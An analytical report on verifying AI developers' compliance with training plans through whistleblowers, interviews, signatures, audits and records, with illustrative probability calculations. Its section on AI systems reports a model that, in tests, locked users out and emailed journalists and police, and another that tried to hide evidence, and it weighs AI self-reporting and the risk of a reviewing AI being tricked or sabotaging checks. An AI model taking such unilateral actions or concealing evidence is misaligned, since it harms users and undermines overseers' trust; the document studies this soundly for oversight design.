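The developer knows that the verifier hasn't read its code, and it can ask its staff afterwards whether the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. An employee can study a suspicious page without a manager noticing.

Private reading can expose honest mistakes as well as lies, because an employee may know something that contradicts a declaration without knowing that anyone has broken a rule. In the example run, the visits could work as follows.

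| Term | Who visits | What they read | What they might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Infrastructure and finance staff | Total operations and chip-hours | An abandoned attempt missing from the total |
| No virology papers | Data team | Data sources and filter settings | A source they added that isn't on the list |
| No reward for reasoning | Engineers who built the environments | The text that each reward function received | An input that the list leaves out |
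| Two pauses | Engineers on shift, testers | Start and end times, checkpoint names | A pause that ended earlier than declared |
| No hacking tasks | Reinforcement learning team | Descriptions of all environments | A description that hides what the task rewards |

The visits would have revealed Anthropic's reward-code error only if an engineer had known which text the code received, or had checked after reading the declaration. They would not reveal virology papers that got through the filter unnoticed.

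This procedure assumes a government that would watch its own engineers to stop them from talking. An engineer in San Francisco can phone a regulator from home, so a reviewer there would not need the guarded building. The regular schedule and the private reading would still be worth having, and they would be cheap. If 300 people each spent four hours on a visit, at an assumed $500 an hour, the total would be $600,000, about what the example developer loses when its chips sit idle for three hours.

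Interviews can also reveal things that employees meant to hide. Employees who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other when asked about details. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. Current lie detectors would be a poor guide. Suppose that three of 300 employees are lying, and that a test flags 80 percent of liars and 10 percent of honest people. It would flag two or three liars and about 30 honest employees.

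National intelligence agencies can work without the developer's cooperation, which makes them more useful against a foreign government than against a company under its own regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies.

Baker and colleagues expect the verification layers that rely on people to be ready first, but say developers could evade them. A developer could restrict a violation to a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, all of whom might lie. It could also send impostors to the interviews. The verifier could check interviewees' publications, test whether they know what someone in their job should know, and compare the size of each team with what is normal. An impostor could also report the deception.

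### Why a list of contributors is not a list of witnesses

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors credited in developers' technical papers to show how many people could report a large violation. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and 287 contributors in all, excluding Microsoft's staff. The corresponding figures were 222 and 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 712 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

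These numbers are a poor guide to how many people would know about a particular breach. Companies define a contributor differently, and counts can vary even for the same model; a later paper found 559 authors for Llama 3. The lists probably leave out people who build data centres or supply equipment, who might notice an undeclared cluster. They also include many people who never saw the reward code. If three of the 287 contributors to GPT-4 had written a reward function, most of the others could truthfully tell an interviewer that they knew of no breach in it.

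A reviewer who interviewed 30 of those 287 people at random would have only a 28 percent chance of meeting at least one of the three. The reviewer would do far better to choose people by role, starting with whoever last changed the code in question.

To defeat technical checks, a developer might need hardware specialists to tamper with chips and data centre staff to install them, as well as the engineers who ran the forbidden training. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because it needs several approvals. Monitoring the hardware can therefore force a developer to involve more potential witnesses.

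### Two plans for an international halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would require prior approval of training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the example run would be 500 times the limit. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit all its code and data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before training began.

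The treaty's technical body would also approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report any it made during the run. A training plan with such a clause could allow safety improvements like the environments Anthropic added after its staff pilot.

The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials who report past or planned violations, along with their relatives. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report, and offer asylum to people who reported and their families. These protections are much broader than those in California's SB 53, which leaves out contractors. The draft doesn't offer rewards, because governments might object to paying each other's citizens to inform on their own countries.

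The draft's plan for using insiders has two weaknesses. First, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, but a researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher who knew of a secret government project would be very unlikely to describe it in front of that government. The private reading that Baker and colleagues propose handles this better, because the supervisors can't see what the employee reads. Second, a surprise inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. An engineer could take a serious personal risk to report a hidden data centre and still not trigger an inspection, although the other country's intelligence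 agencies would have the report.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. Scher later examined how to enforce its ban on certain AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target and ranked informally by cost and benefit. He ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects and considers them, along with intelligence gathering, probably the most effective method for that purpose. For declared organisations, which are closer to the example developer, he prefers automated methods, such as having an AI system review all the code, and ranks full-time human auditors next.

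Scher also suggests a statement signed by five or more employees from different divisions, declaring that no forbidden research is under way or planned. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The statement might work better if, as with sub-certifications, each person signed only for their own part. Unlike Baker and colleagues, he would fund research into lie detection, though he concedes that scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening staff.

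### How an audit can expose the person who reported

Regular visits hide who spoke to the reviewer, but the reviewer's later actions can reveal that person. If only three engineers knew which inputs a reward function used, and the reviewer asks for its logs a week after their visits, the company can narrow its suspects to those three. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, model this problem mathematically, using an auditor who receives confidential reports about several organisations and repeatedly chooses one to audit. They cautiously assume that the audited organisation knows the auditor's method and everything about the reports except whether one particular person filed one.

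Let R be the full record of reports and R′ the same record with one report added or removed. M(R) is the sequence of audits that the auditor's method produces from R, which is partly random. The method protects each report to level δ if, for every such pair and every set A of possible audit sequences,

Pr[M(R) ∈ A] ≤ Pr[M(R′) ∈ A] + δ

One report can't change the probability of any pattern of audits by more than δ. If δ is 0, the audits reveal nothing, but the auditor has to ignore the reports. If δ is 1, there is no protection.

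Suppose a reviewer oversees ten developers and audits one each round, always picking the one with the most reports and breaking ties at random. Nobody has reported anything until one engineer reports the example developer. This raises the developer's chance of being audited next from 10 percent to 100 percent. If its managers had thought the engineer equally likely to report or stay silent, an audit should make them about 91 percent sure that the engineer reported.

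Suppose the reviewer wants δ to be 0.1. The traditional solution is to ignore the reports with some probability p and pick a developer at random. The reported developer's chance of an audit is then (1 − p) + p/10, which must not exceed 20 percent, so the reviewer has to ignore the reports at least 89 percent of the time. Even if 100 people had reported that developer and nobody had reported the others, its chance of an audit would still be only 20 percent. Richter and Kusner prove that, with simple randomisation, the reviewer can never beat a completely random choice by more than δ.

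In their own method, the auditor keeps a running count of reports about each organisation, adds random noise to every count, and audits the organisation with the highest noisy total. That organisation's count then restarts from zero. The noise hides a single report but not a large lead. For 100 rounds and a δ of 0.1, their formulas imply that the noise has a standard deviation of about ten reports in a count that has run for all 100 rounds. If one of the ten developers were 40 reports ahead of each of the others at that point, the auditor would pick the wrong one at most about 2 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent under simple randomisation. Planning for 1,000 rounds instead of 100 would need only slightly more noise.

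Richter and Kusner also simulated 1,000 rounds with 50 organisations, one of which attracted five times as many reports as each of the others. Their method did nearly as well as an auditor who followed the reports without hiding anything. They had no data from real audits, and they assumed that the auditor never leaks.

Under the guarantee, managers who start out undecided about whether an engineer reported can guess correctly at most 55 percent of the time on average. A particular audit can give them stronger evidence than this average suggests, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound to a nervous engineer. In the simple randomisation example, an audit is twice as likely if the engineer reported, so managers who see one should raise the probability they assign to a report from 50 to 67 percent.

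The bigger problem for AI training is that breaches may have very few witnesses. Forty people might report a company that mistreats its staff, but perhaps three could report a faulty reward function. Even if all three did, the guarantee would let their reports raise the chance of an audit by at most 30 percentage points, from 10 to 40 percent. Any method that provides the guarantee has this limit.

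A reviewer who examines every finished run can avoid choosing between developers. Because every run is audited, an audit does not reveal that anyone made a report, and the reviewer only has to hide why it covers certain logs. Suppose a run used 500 environments and an engineer reported one of them. If reviewers normally open one log at random, opening the reported one multiplies the odds that someone reported it by 500. If they normally open 100 and make sure the reported one is among them, the odds rise only fivefold. If a computer searches all 500, no one can infer a report from which logs were searched. Automated tests of reward code would therefore find more faults and also protect the people who report them.

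### Evaluators who work inside the company

Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies has long-standing precedents in other industries. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Each plant has two, according to Scher and colleagues. American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present.

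An evaluator in the building could watch the step counter during a pause and ask to see a log the same afternoon. Engineers would find it easier to talk to someone they saw every day, and a conversation at work would attract less suspicion than a trip to a regulator's office. But SB 53 doesn't protect reports to private auditors, so a law based on Amodei's proposal would need to protect reports to the evaluators.

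However, evaluators can't see everything. The METR team that worked inside Anthropic in 2026 conducted around fifteen interviews in eleven weeks. At that rate, it would take four years to interview everyone credited on GPT-4. METR was studying the pace of research, not checking a training run. A dedicated team would be faster, but it would still have to choose whom to interview. Evaluators who spend years at one company may also come to share its view of what matters, so the agency that employs them should probably rotate them.

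Amodei also proposes that developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is enough time to interview everyone with a relevant role, but too little to rely on people coming forward on their own, since many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied took longer to make a first report.

### When AI systems do the work

All these proposals depend on people seeing what happens in a training run. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number who do, though they expect some to remain as managers, data centre staff and supervisors of AI systems. Automation would hide some violations more than others. Someone would still have to give the order to skip a pause, and a compute overrun would still produce invoices. But if AI agents write the environments and the reward code, it may be that no engineer has read the line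 that passes the model's reasoning to the reward. Staff would then be unable to report it and could truthfully deny knowing about it.

Scher points out that automation also helps verification, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A company can store every instruction an agent received and every file it changed. A reviewer with access to those records could see who asked for a change without relying on anyone's memory. But the developer would hold the records and could delete them.

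AI systems could also report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove this training, but the people who removed it would be witnesses. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of research could probably produce AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

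There is some evidence on whether models report wrongdoing, but none on whether they report breaches of training plans. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had access to a command line and was told to take initiative, it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that the model might do this on the basis of incomplete or misleading information. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested a range of models on staged cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or came with a detailed workflow.

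Those results make AI reports an unreliable safeguard, because the developer writes the instructions and the workflow, and changing them could make reports rarer, perhaps unintentionally, even if the model's training stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide evidence, and the bug in Anthropic's effort to teach Claude Fable 5 to admit bad behaviour, add to the doubt. A thousand copies of one model are also less useful than a thousand independent witnesses, because if one copy misses a fault, the others probably will too.

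False reports could also burden the reviewer. If agents completed a million tasks during the example run and wrongly reported a breach in one of every 10,000, the reviewer would have 100 false reports to examine. That may be manageable if each report includes a file and line that a person or another program can check.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI systems should be able to report their own producers, but only within a system of rules. An AI system would send its report through an authorised channel to the company's compliance office, an independent auditor or a regulator. An institution would check that the report was consistent with the evidence, hide the identity of its source and open an investigation. It would treat a leak through any other channel as an unauthorised disclosure. Except in urgent cases, the report would go to the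 compliance office first. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it works poorly if managers ordered the breach. They could modify the system before it reported again, in ways that an employer can't change an employee.

Slavkovik and colleagues also ask whether the EU's whistleblower protections would cover an engineer who builds an AI system to report violations. The engineer might build it months before anything went wrong, with no particular violation in mind. Few engineers would risk building such a system until legislators settled the question.

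A reviewer could avoid some of these problems by using a separate AI system that the developer can't retrain to search the code and logs. This is the automated code review that Scher ranks first for declared organisations. The main difficulties he sees are proving that the review covers all the code and making sure that nobody can trick the reviewing system and that it doesn't sabotage the check. The plan could also require a named engineer to read the reward code of every environment before it is used in training, even if an AI agent wrote the code, so that the reviewer has someone to interview.

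## How much a report, a silence and a signature are worth

Evidence from people is useful to a reviewer only if those people would have acted differently had the developer followed its plan. The table compares nine claims that turned out to be false or very probably false.

| Claim | Who could know | Records to check | What exposed the truth | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union has no biological weapons programme | Thousands of staff, in separate compartments | None open to outsiders | A defector | 17 years after signing the treaty |
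| Iraq has only a small defensive project | A small research staff and senior officials | Purchasing records | The purchases, then a general's departure | About three years |
| Iraq has weapons laboratories on trucks (Curveball) | Staff at the plant he named | The building itself | UN inspectors, then questioning by the CIA | Three to four years to the first inspection |
| HealthSouth's accounts are accurate | Finance chiefs and other executives | The company's books | A finance chief who went to prosecutors | Seven months after the oath |
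| MORSECORP's security score is 104 | Its security staff | A consultant's assessment | The consultant, then the head of security | 18 months to the consultant's finding |
| Texas A&M has no infection to report | The worker and several officials | The diagnosis and university files | A watchdog group's records request | A year after the diagnosis |
| Cambridge Analytica has deleted the Facebook data | Staff who ran the servers | The servers, with a warrant | A former employee and reporters | 27 months after the first assurance |
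| Huawei trained its Pangu model from scratch | The training group and engineers who adapted the model | The published weights | Outsiders who compared the weights | About a month |
| Anthropic keeps reasoning out of the reward | Anyone who read the reward inputs | The reward inputs | The company's own disclosure | At least three models later |

In every case except the Soviet one, evidence existed that could have settled the question, but the organisation under suspicion usually controlled it. Outsiders made the first breakthrough where they could get the evidence themselves, from Iraq's purchases, Texas A&M's public records and Huawei's published weights. Only the Huawei and HealthSouth claims were discredited in well under a year.

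The table includes only cases where somebody eventually found the truth, so it can't show how often people report a breach. It leaves out EcoHealth's disputed virus experiment because nobody outside Wuhan has been able to check the notebooks.

### Turning evidence into odds

A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if the developer broke the plan than if it kept to it. The reviewer multiplies the odds of a breach by this ratio:

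odds after = odds before × P(evidence | plan broken) / P(evidence | plan kept)

A 10 percent chance of a breach means odds of 1 to 9. Let d be the chance that someone reports a real breach, and f the chance that someone reports a breach when there is none. A report multiplies those odds by d/f, and silence multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), a theoretical paper about accusations, uses the same kind of ratio as d/f to measure how informative a witness's report is.

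Nobody has measured d or f for AI training, so all the inputs here and in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

| Evidence | Assumptions | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a breach, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | d = 5%, f near 0 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Silence | d = 1/3, f near 0 | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| Silence | d = 90%, f near 0 | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| A report | d = 1/3, f = 2% | 16.7 | 65% |
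| A signature | 90% of executives sign after a breach, 99% otherwise | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| A refusal to sign | The same | 10 | 53% |
| A signature from someone who doesn't know | Equally likely to sign either way | 1 | 10% |

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that one-third of large frauds are detected. Employees alone publicly expose about 5 percent, and at that rate their silence is almost no evidence that fraud is absent. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (2013) derives the same pattern for symptoms missing from a report. The likelihood ratio for an unreported symptom approaches 0 if people almost always report the symptom when it is present, and 1 if they seldom do.

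The weight of a report depends heavily on f. If f were 10 percent instead of 2, a report would raise the chance of a breach to only 27 percent. The result also depends on how likely a breach seemed before the report. A reviewer who started at 1 percent should move to about 14 percent, which is enough to justify opening the logs but not punishing anyone.

A signature changes the odds so little because nearly everyone signs. This is consistent with the weak and disputed reaction of share prices to the sworn statements of August 2002. A refusal is much stronger evidence if innocent executives rarely refuse. But if cautious lawyers told one honest executive in ten not to sign, and executives in breach refused no more often, a refusal would not be evidence of a breach.

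### Why a hundred witnesses may be little better than ten

If n people know about a breach and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

d = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten witnesses, d therefore reaches 90 percent when p is only about 0.21. With 100 witnesses, a p of 0.023 is enough. On this arithmetic, a secret that many people share should soon come out.

But witnesses at one company are rarely independent. They may all believe in its mission, fear the same manager, hold shares that would lose value, work under the same secrecy rules, or have heard the same false assurance that the reviewer approved a change. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a shared influence like these silences all ten witnesses, and that otherwise each has a 21 percent chance of reporting. Then d falls from 90 to about 68 percent, and silence lowers the chance of a breach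 to 3.5 percent instead of 1.1 percent. However many people knew, d could not exceed 75 percent, and silence could not lower the chance of a breach below 2.7 percent.

Beri and Baker found a possible sign that willingness to report varies between organisations. Of the organisations in their 30 cases, at least two-thirds had an earlier whistleblower and at least half had a later one. But the median organisation had about 38,000 employees, so several whistleblowers over the years may only reflect size.

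Witnesses also affect each other by waiting for someone else to act. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, models people who each decide whether to pay a cost for an outcome that needs only one volunteer, such as reporting malpractice. Some people value the outcome more than the cost and would act if they were alone. In a group, they are tempted to leave it to others. They are indifferent between acting and waiting when

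(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

where c is the cost of reporting, b is the value they place on exposure, and the left side is the chance that all the others stay silent. If exposure is worth five times the cost and enough people are willing to report, each of ten witnesses reports with a probability of about 16 percent, and d is 83 percent. With 100 witnesses, each is so much less likely to report that d falls slightly, to 80 percent.

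Campos-Mercade tested the idea in an experiment in which one, two or three people with €10 each could pay €3 to give a stranger €5. Those who had paid when alone were less likely to pay in a group if they knew most of the others had also paid when alone. In 48 of 80 earlier bystander studies, a person in need was more likely to get help from a group than from a single bystander, and in the other 32 a single bystander was more likely to help. Groups did worse when a lone bystander had more than about an 80 percent chance of helping.

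Few employees are that willing to risk their careers, so extra witnesses should usually help a reviewer, though less than the simple formula implies. *Reporting Fraud*, an experiment with managers, found that people with strong evidence were more likely to report a fraud if they believed nobody else knew about it, but that this belief made no difference when the evidence was weak. A reviewer could make engineers less likely to wait for one another by asking each of them individually, since none could then assume that a colleague had already answered.

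Extra witnesses also raise f. If 300 employees each have a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a breach by mistake, the chance of at least one false report is 26 percent. Even if d were 90 percent, at least one report would raise the chance of a breach only from 10 to 28 percent. The reviewer would need to check how many people reported and whether they had seen the breach themselves. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* also finds that accusations stay informative when one witness's observation reveals nothing about what another has seen, which isn't the case for two engineers who heard the same rumour.

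### Grimes's model of leaks

The best-known attempt to estimate p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each of N people who share a secret has a probability p of leaking it in a year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it. The chance L that the secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

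Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure when it came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
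| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes then applied the lowest value to popular conspiracy theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the moon landings were fake, the hoax would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

The model gives smaller groups a much lower chance of a leak. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but with the p from PRISM, 1,000 people would have a 96 percent chance of keeping a secret for ten years. For 300 people over the 145 days of the example run, d ranges from 0.05 percent with the PRISM value to 2.8 percent with the FBI value. At either figure, silence when the run ends would barely change the reviewer's belief.

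Critics have disputed nearly every input. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that three cases are far too few, that none involves a small group, and that the numbers of people are guesses. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. Grimes deliberately chose high counts to make p low and so favour the conspirators. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p would be 100 times higher, and d for 300 people in the example run would be about 4.5 percent.

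The original curves for groups that shrink over time were also wrong, because they allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall as its keepers died. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* and pointed out that the main results didn't change because they assumed a group of constant size. On the journal's website, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016) argued in *Responses do not address the heart of the mathematical flaws* that what remained was a standard probability curve with unsupported inputs, and that statisticians had published models with changing probabilities in 1972.

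The formula also wrongly treats φ, a probability that can't exceed 1, as a yearly rate of leaks. This makes the estimated chance of exposure too low over short periods, with a maximum of 33 percent within 145 days, however many people knew about the breach.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022), a philosophy paper, gives the fullest criticism. Hagen's most important objection is that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. Grimes accepts that this could make p too high but thinks his cautious head counts more than compensate. Hagen also counts the Tuskegee secret as lasting 40 years, from 1932, whereas Grimes counted only from when penicillin, in his view, made the study unethical. Hagen goes too far in claiming that this precedent alone defeats the argument, because Grimes's own model gives a secret of that size about a one in three chance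 of lasting 40 years.

Hagen is more convincing about leaks that fail. In 2006, AT&T technician Mark Klein described the company's cooperation with the NSA. Two NSA employees also raised concerns, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. US health service staff who opposed the Tuskegee study sent an editorial to two national newspapers, and nothing happened. A reviewer should therefore set d to the chance that a report arrives and is specific enough to check, which is lower than the chance that somebody talks.

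Hagen also discusses an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three people who exposed Grimes's cases had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions. That is encouraging for a reviewer, because a tester or an infrastructure engineer may report a breach that the team responsible would hide.

### A skipped pause and a faulty reward function

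Silence can be much better evidence about one term of a plan than about another. Suppose that 40 people would notice if the example developer skipped a pause, but only three engineers know what text a certain reward function receives. A written rule forbids including the model's reasoning in that text, but the three engineers have only a 50 percent chance of noticing if it is included. Each person who knows of a breach has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, and there is a 25 percent chance that something silences the whole group.

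| | Skipped pause | Reasoning in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one report if all who could know did, and acted independently | 98.5% | 27% |
| d, after allowing for group silence and failure to notice | 74% | 10% |
| f, the chance of a mistaken report | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a breach after silence | 3% | 9% |
| Chance of a breach after a report | 80% | 69% |

Silence is fairly good evidence that the developer paused, though a reviewer who ignored the risk of group silence would put the chance of a breach at 0.2 percent, about 17 times too low. Silence is almost no evidence about the reward function. A report about the reward function carries considerable weight because only three people could report it mistakenly. But if the engineers often confused stored text with scored text, f could be 5 percent, and a report would raise the chance of a breach to only about 18 percent.

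Interviews would be of limited help with the reward function. If private questioning raised each engineer's chance of reporting a breach they knew about from 10 to 60 percent, three denials would still leave the chance of a breach near 7 percent, because the engineers may never have noticed it. At least 90 percent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, but an engineer may see only one part of a training run.

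Reading a sample of the inputs works much better. If a breach would put reasoning into 1 percent of the inputs, finding none in a sample of 300 lowers the chance of a breach from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. If a breach would put reasoning into only 0.1 percent of them, the same finding lowers the chance only to 7.6 percent.

This difference should also guide whom the reviewer interviews. Baker and colleagues note that limiting visits to the most relevant employees would mean far fewer visits but might reduce coverage. For the reward function, the reviewer loses little by interviewing only the three engineers. For the pause, it makes sense to include people outside the training team, such as data centre staff, because a single manager or shared loyalty is less likely to keep everyone silent.

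### How signatures, channels and records change each other's value

A signature is worth more if the signer is likely to know about a breach and unlikely to lie about it. Let k be the chance that the signer learns of a real breach before signing, and h the chance that a signer who knows refuses to sign. If innocent refusals are equally rare whether or not there was a breach, the signature's likelihood ratio is

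1 − kh

| What the reviewer requires | k | h | Chance of a breach after a signature, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature alone | 20% | 50% | 9.1% |
| A signature, with logs kept that could expose a lie | 20% | 90% | 8.4% |
| A signature after the signer has read all staff reports and the results of a check | 90% | 50% | 5.8% |
| All of these | 90% | 90% | 2.1% |

Keeping the logs does little by itself, because a signer who is unaware of a problem isn't lying and has no reason to fear being caught. It matters much more once a reporting channel and a proper check have made it unlikely that the signer is unaware. If the reviewer has already read the clean results of the check, a signature based on those results adds little, and giving it full weight would count the same evidence twice.

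Signatures can also discourage reports, as they did in the experiment on sub-certifications. Suppose that d is one-third without a signature, and that a signature discourages a quarter of those reports. The chance of a breach after a signature and silence is then 7.0 percent, slightly higher than the 6.9 percent after silence alone. Reports could instead increase if the reviewer showed the signed statement to the staff. If that raised d to one-half, the chance of a breach after a signature and silence would be 4.8 percent.

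A better channel makes silence more informative, even if it also brings in more mistaken reports. If anonymity doubled d from one-third to two-thirds and f from 2 to 4 percent, a report would be as strong evidence as before, but silence would lower the chance of a breach to 3.7 percent instead of about 7. Someone would also have to investigate twice as many false reports. Protection against retaliation, including the plausible deniability that Richter and Kusner want audits to preserve, is especially useful because fear can silence a whole group at once. In the skipped-pause example, reducing the chance of group silence from 25 to 10 percent would lower the chance of a breach, given silence, from 3 to 1.3 percent.

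Retained records help a reviewer most when they have just received a report and think a breach is 65 percent likely. At that probability, rejecting the run would punish a compliant developer about one time in three, and accepting it would usually let a breach through. If the report names an environment and a date, the reviewer can check the log. Suppose the log would confirm a true report 95 percent of the time and a false one 1 percent of the time. The chance of a breach then rises above 99 percent if the log confirms the report, and falls to about 9 percent if it doesn't.

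A developer could try to avoid that test by deleting the log. If the plan required it to keep the log, and developers lose such logs 30 percent of the time after a breach but only 5 percent otherwise, a missing log would raise the estimated chance of a breach from 65 to 92 percent. Without that requirement, an honest developer might have deleted the log to save storage, so its absence would be much weaker evidence of a breach.
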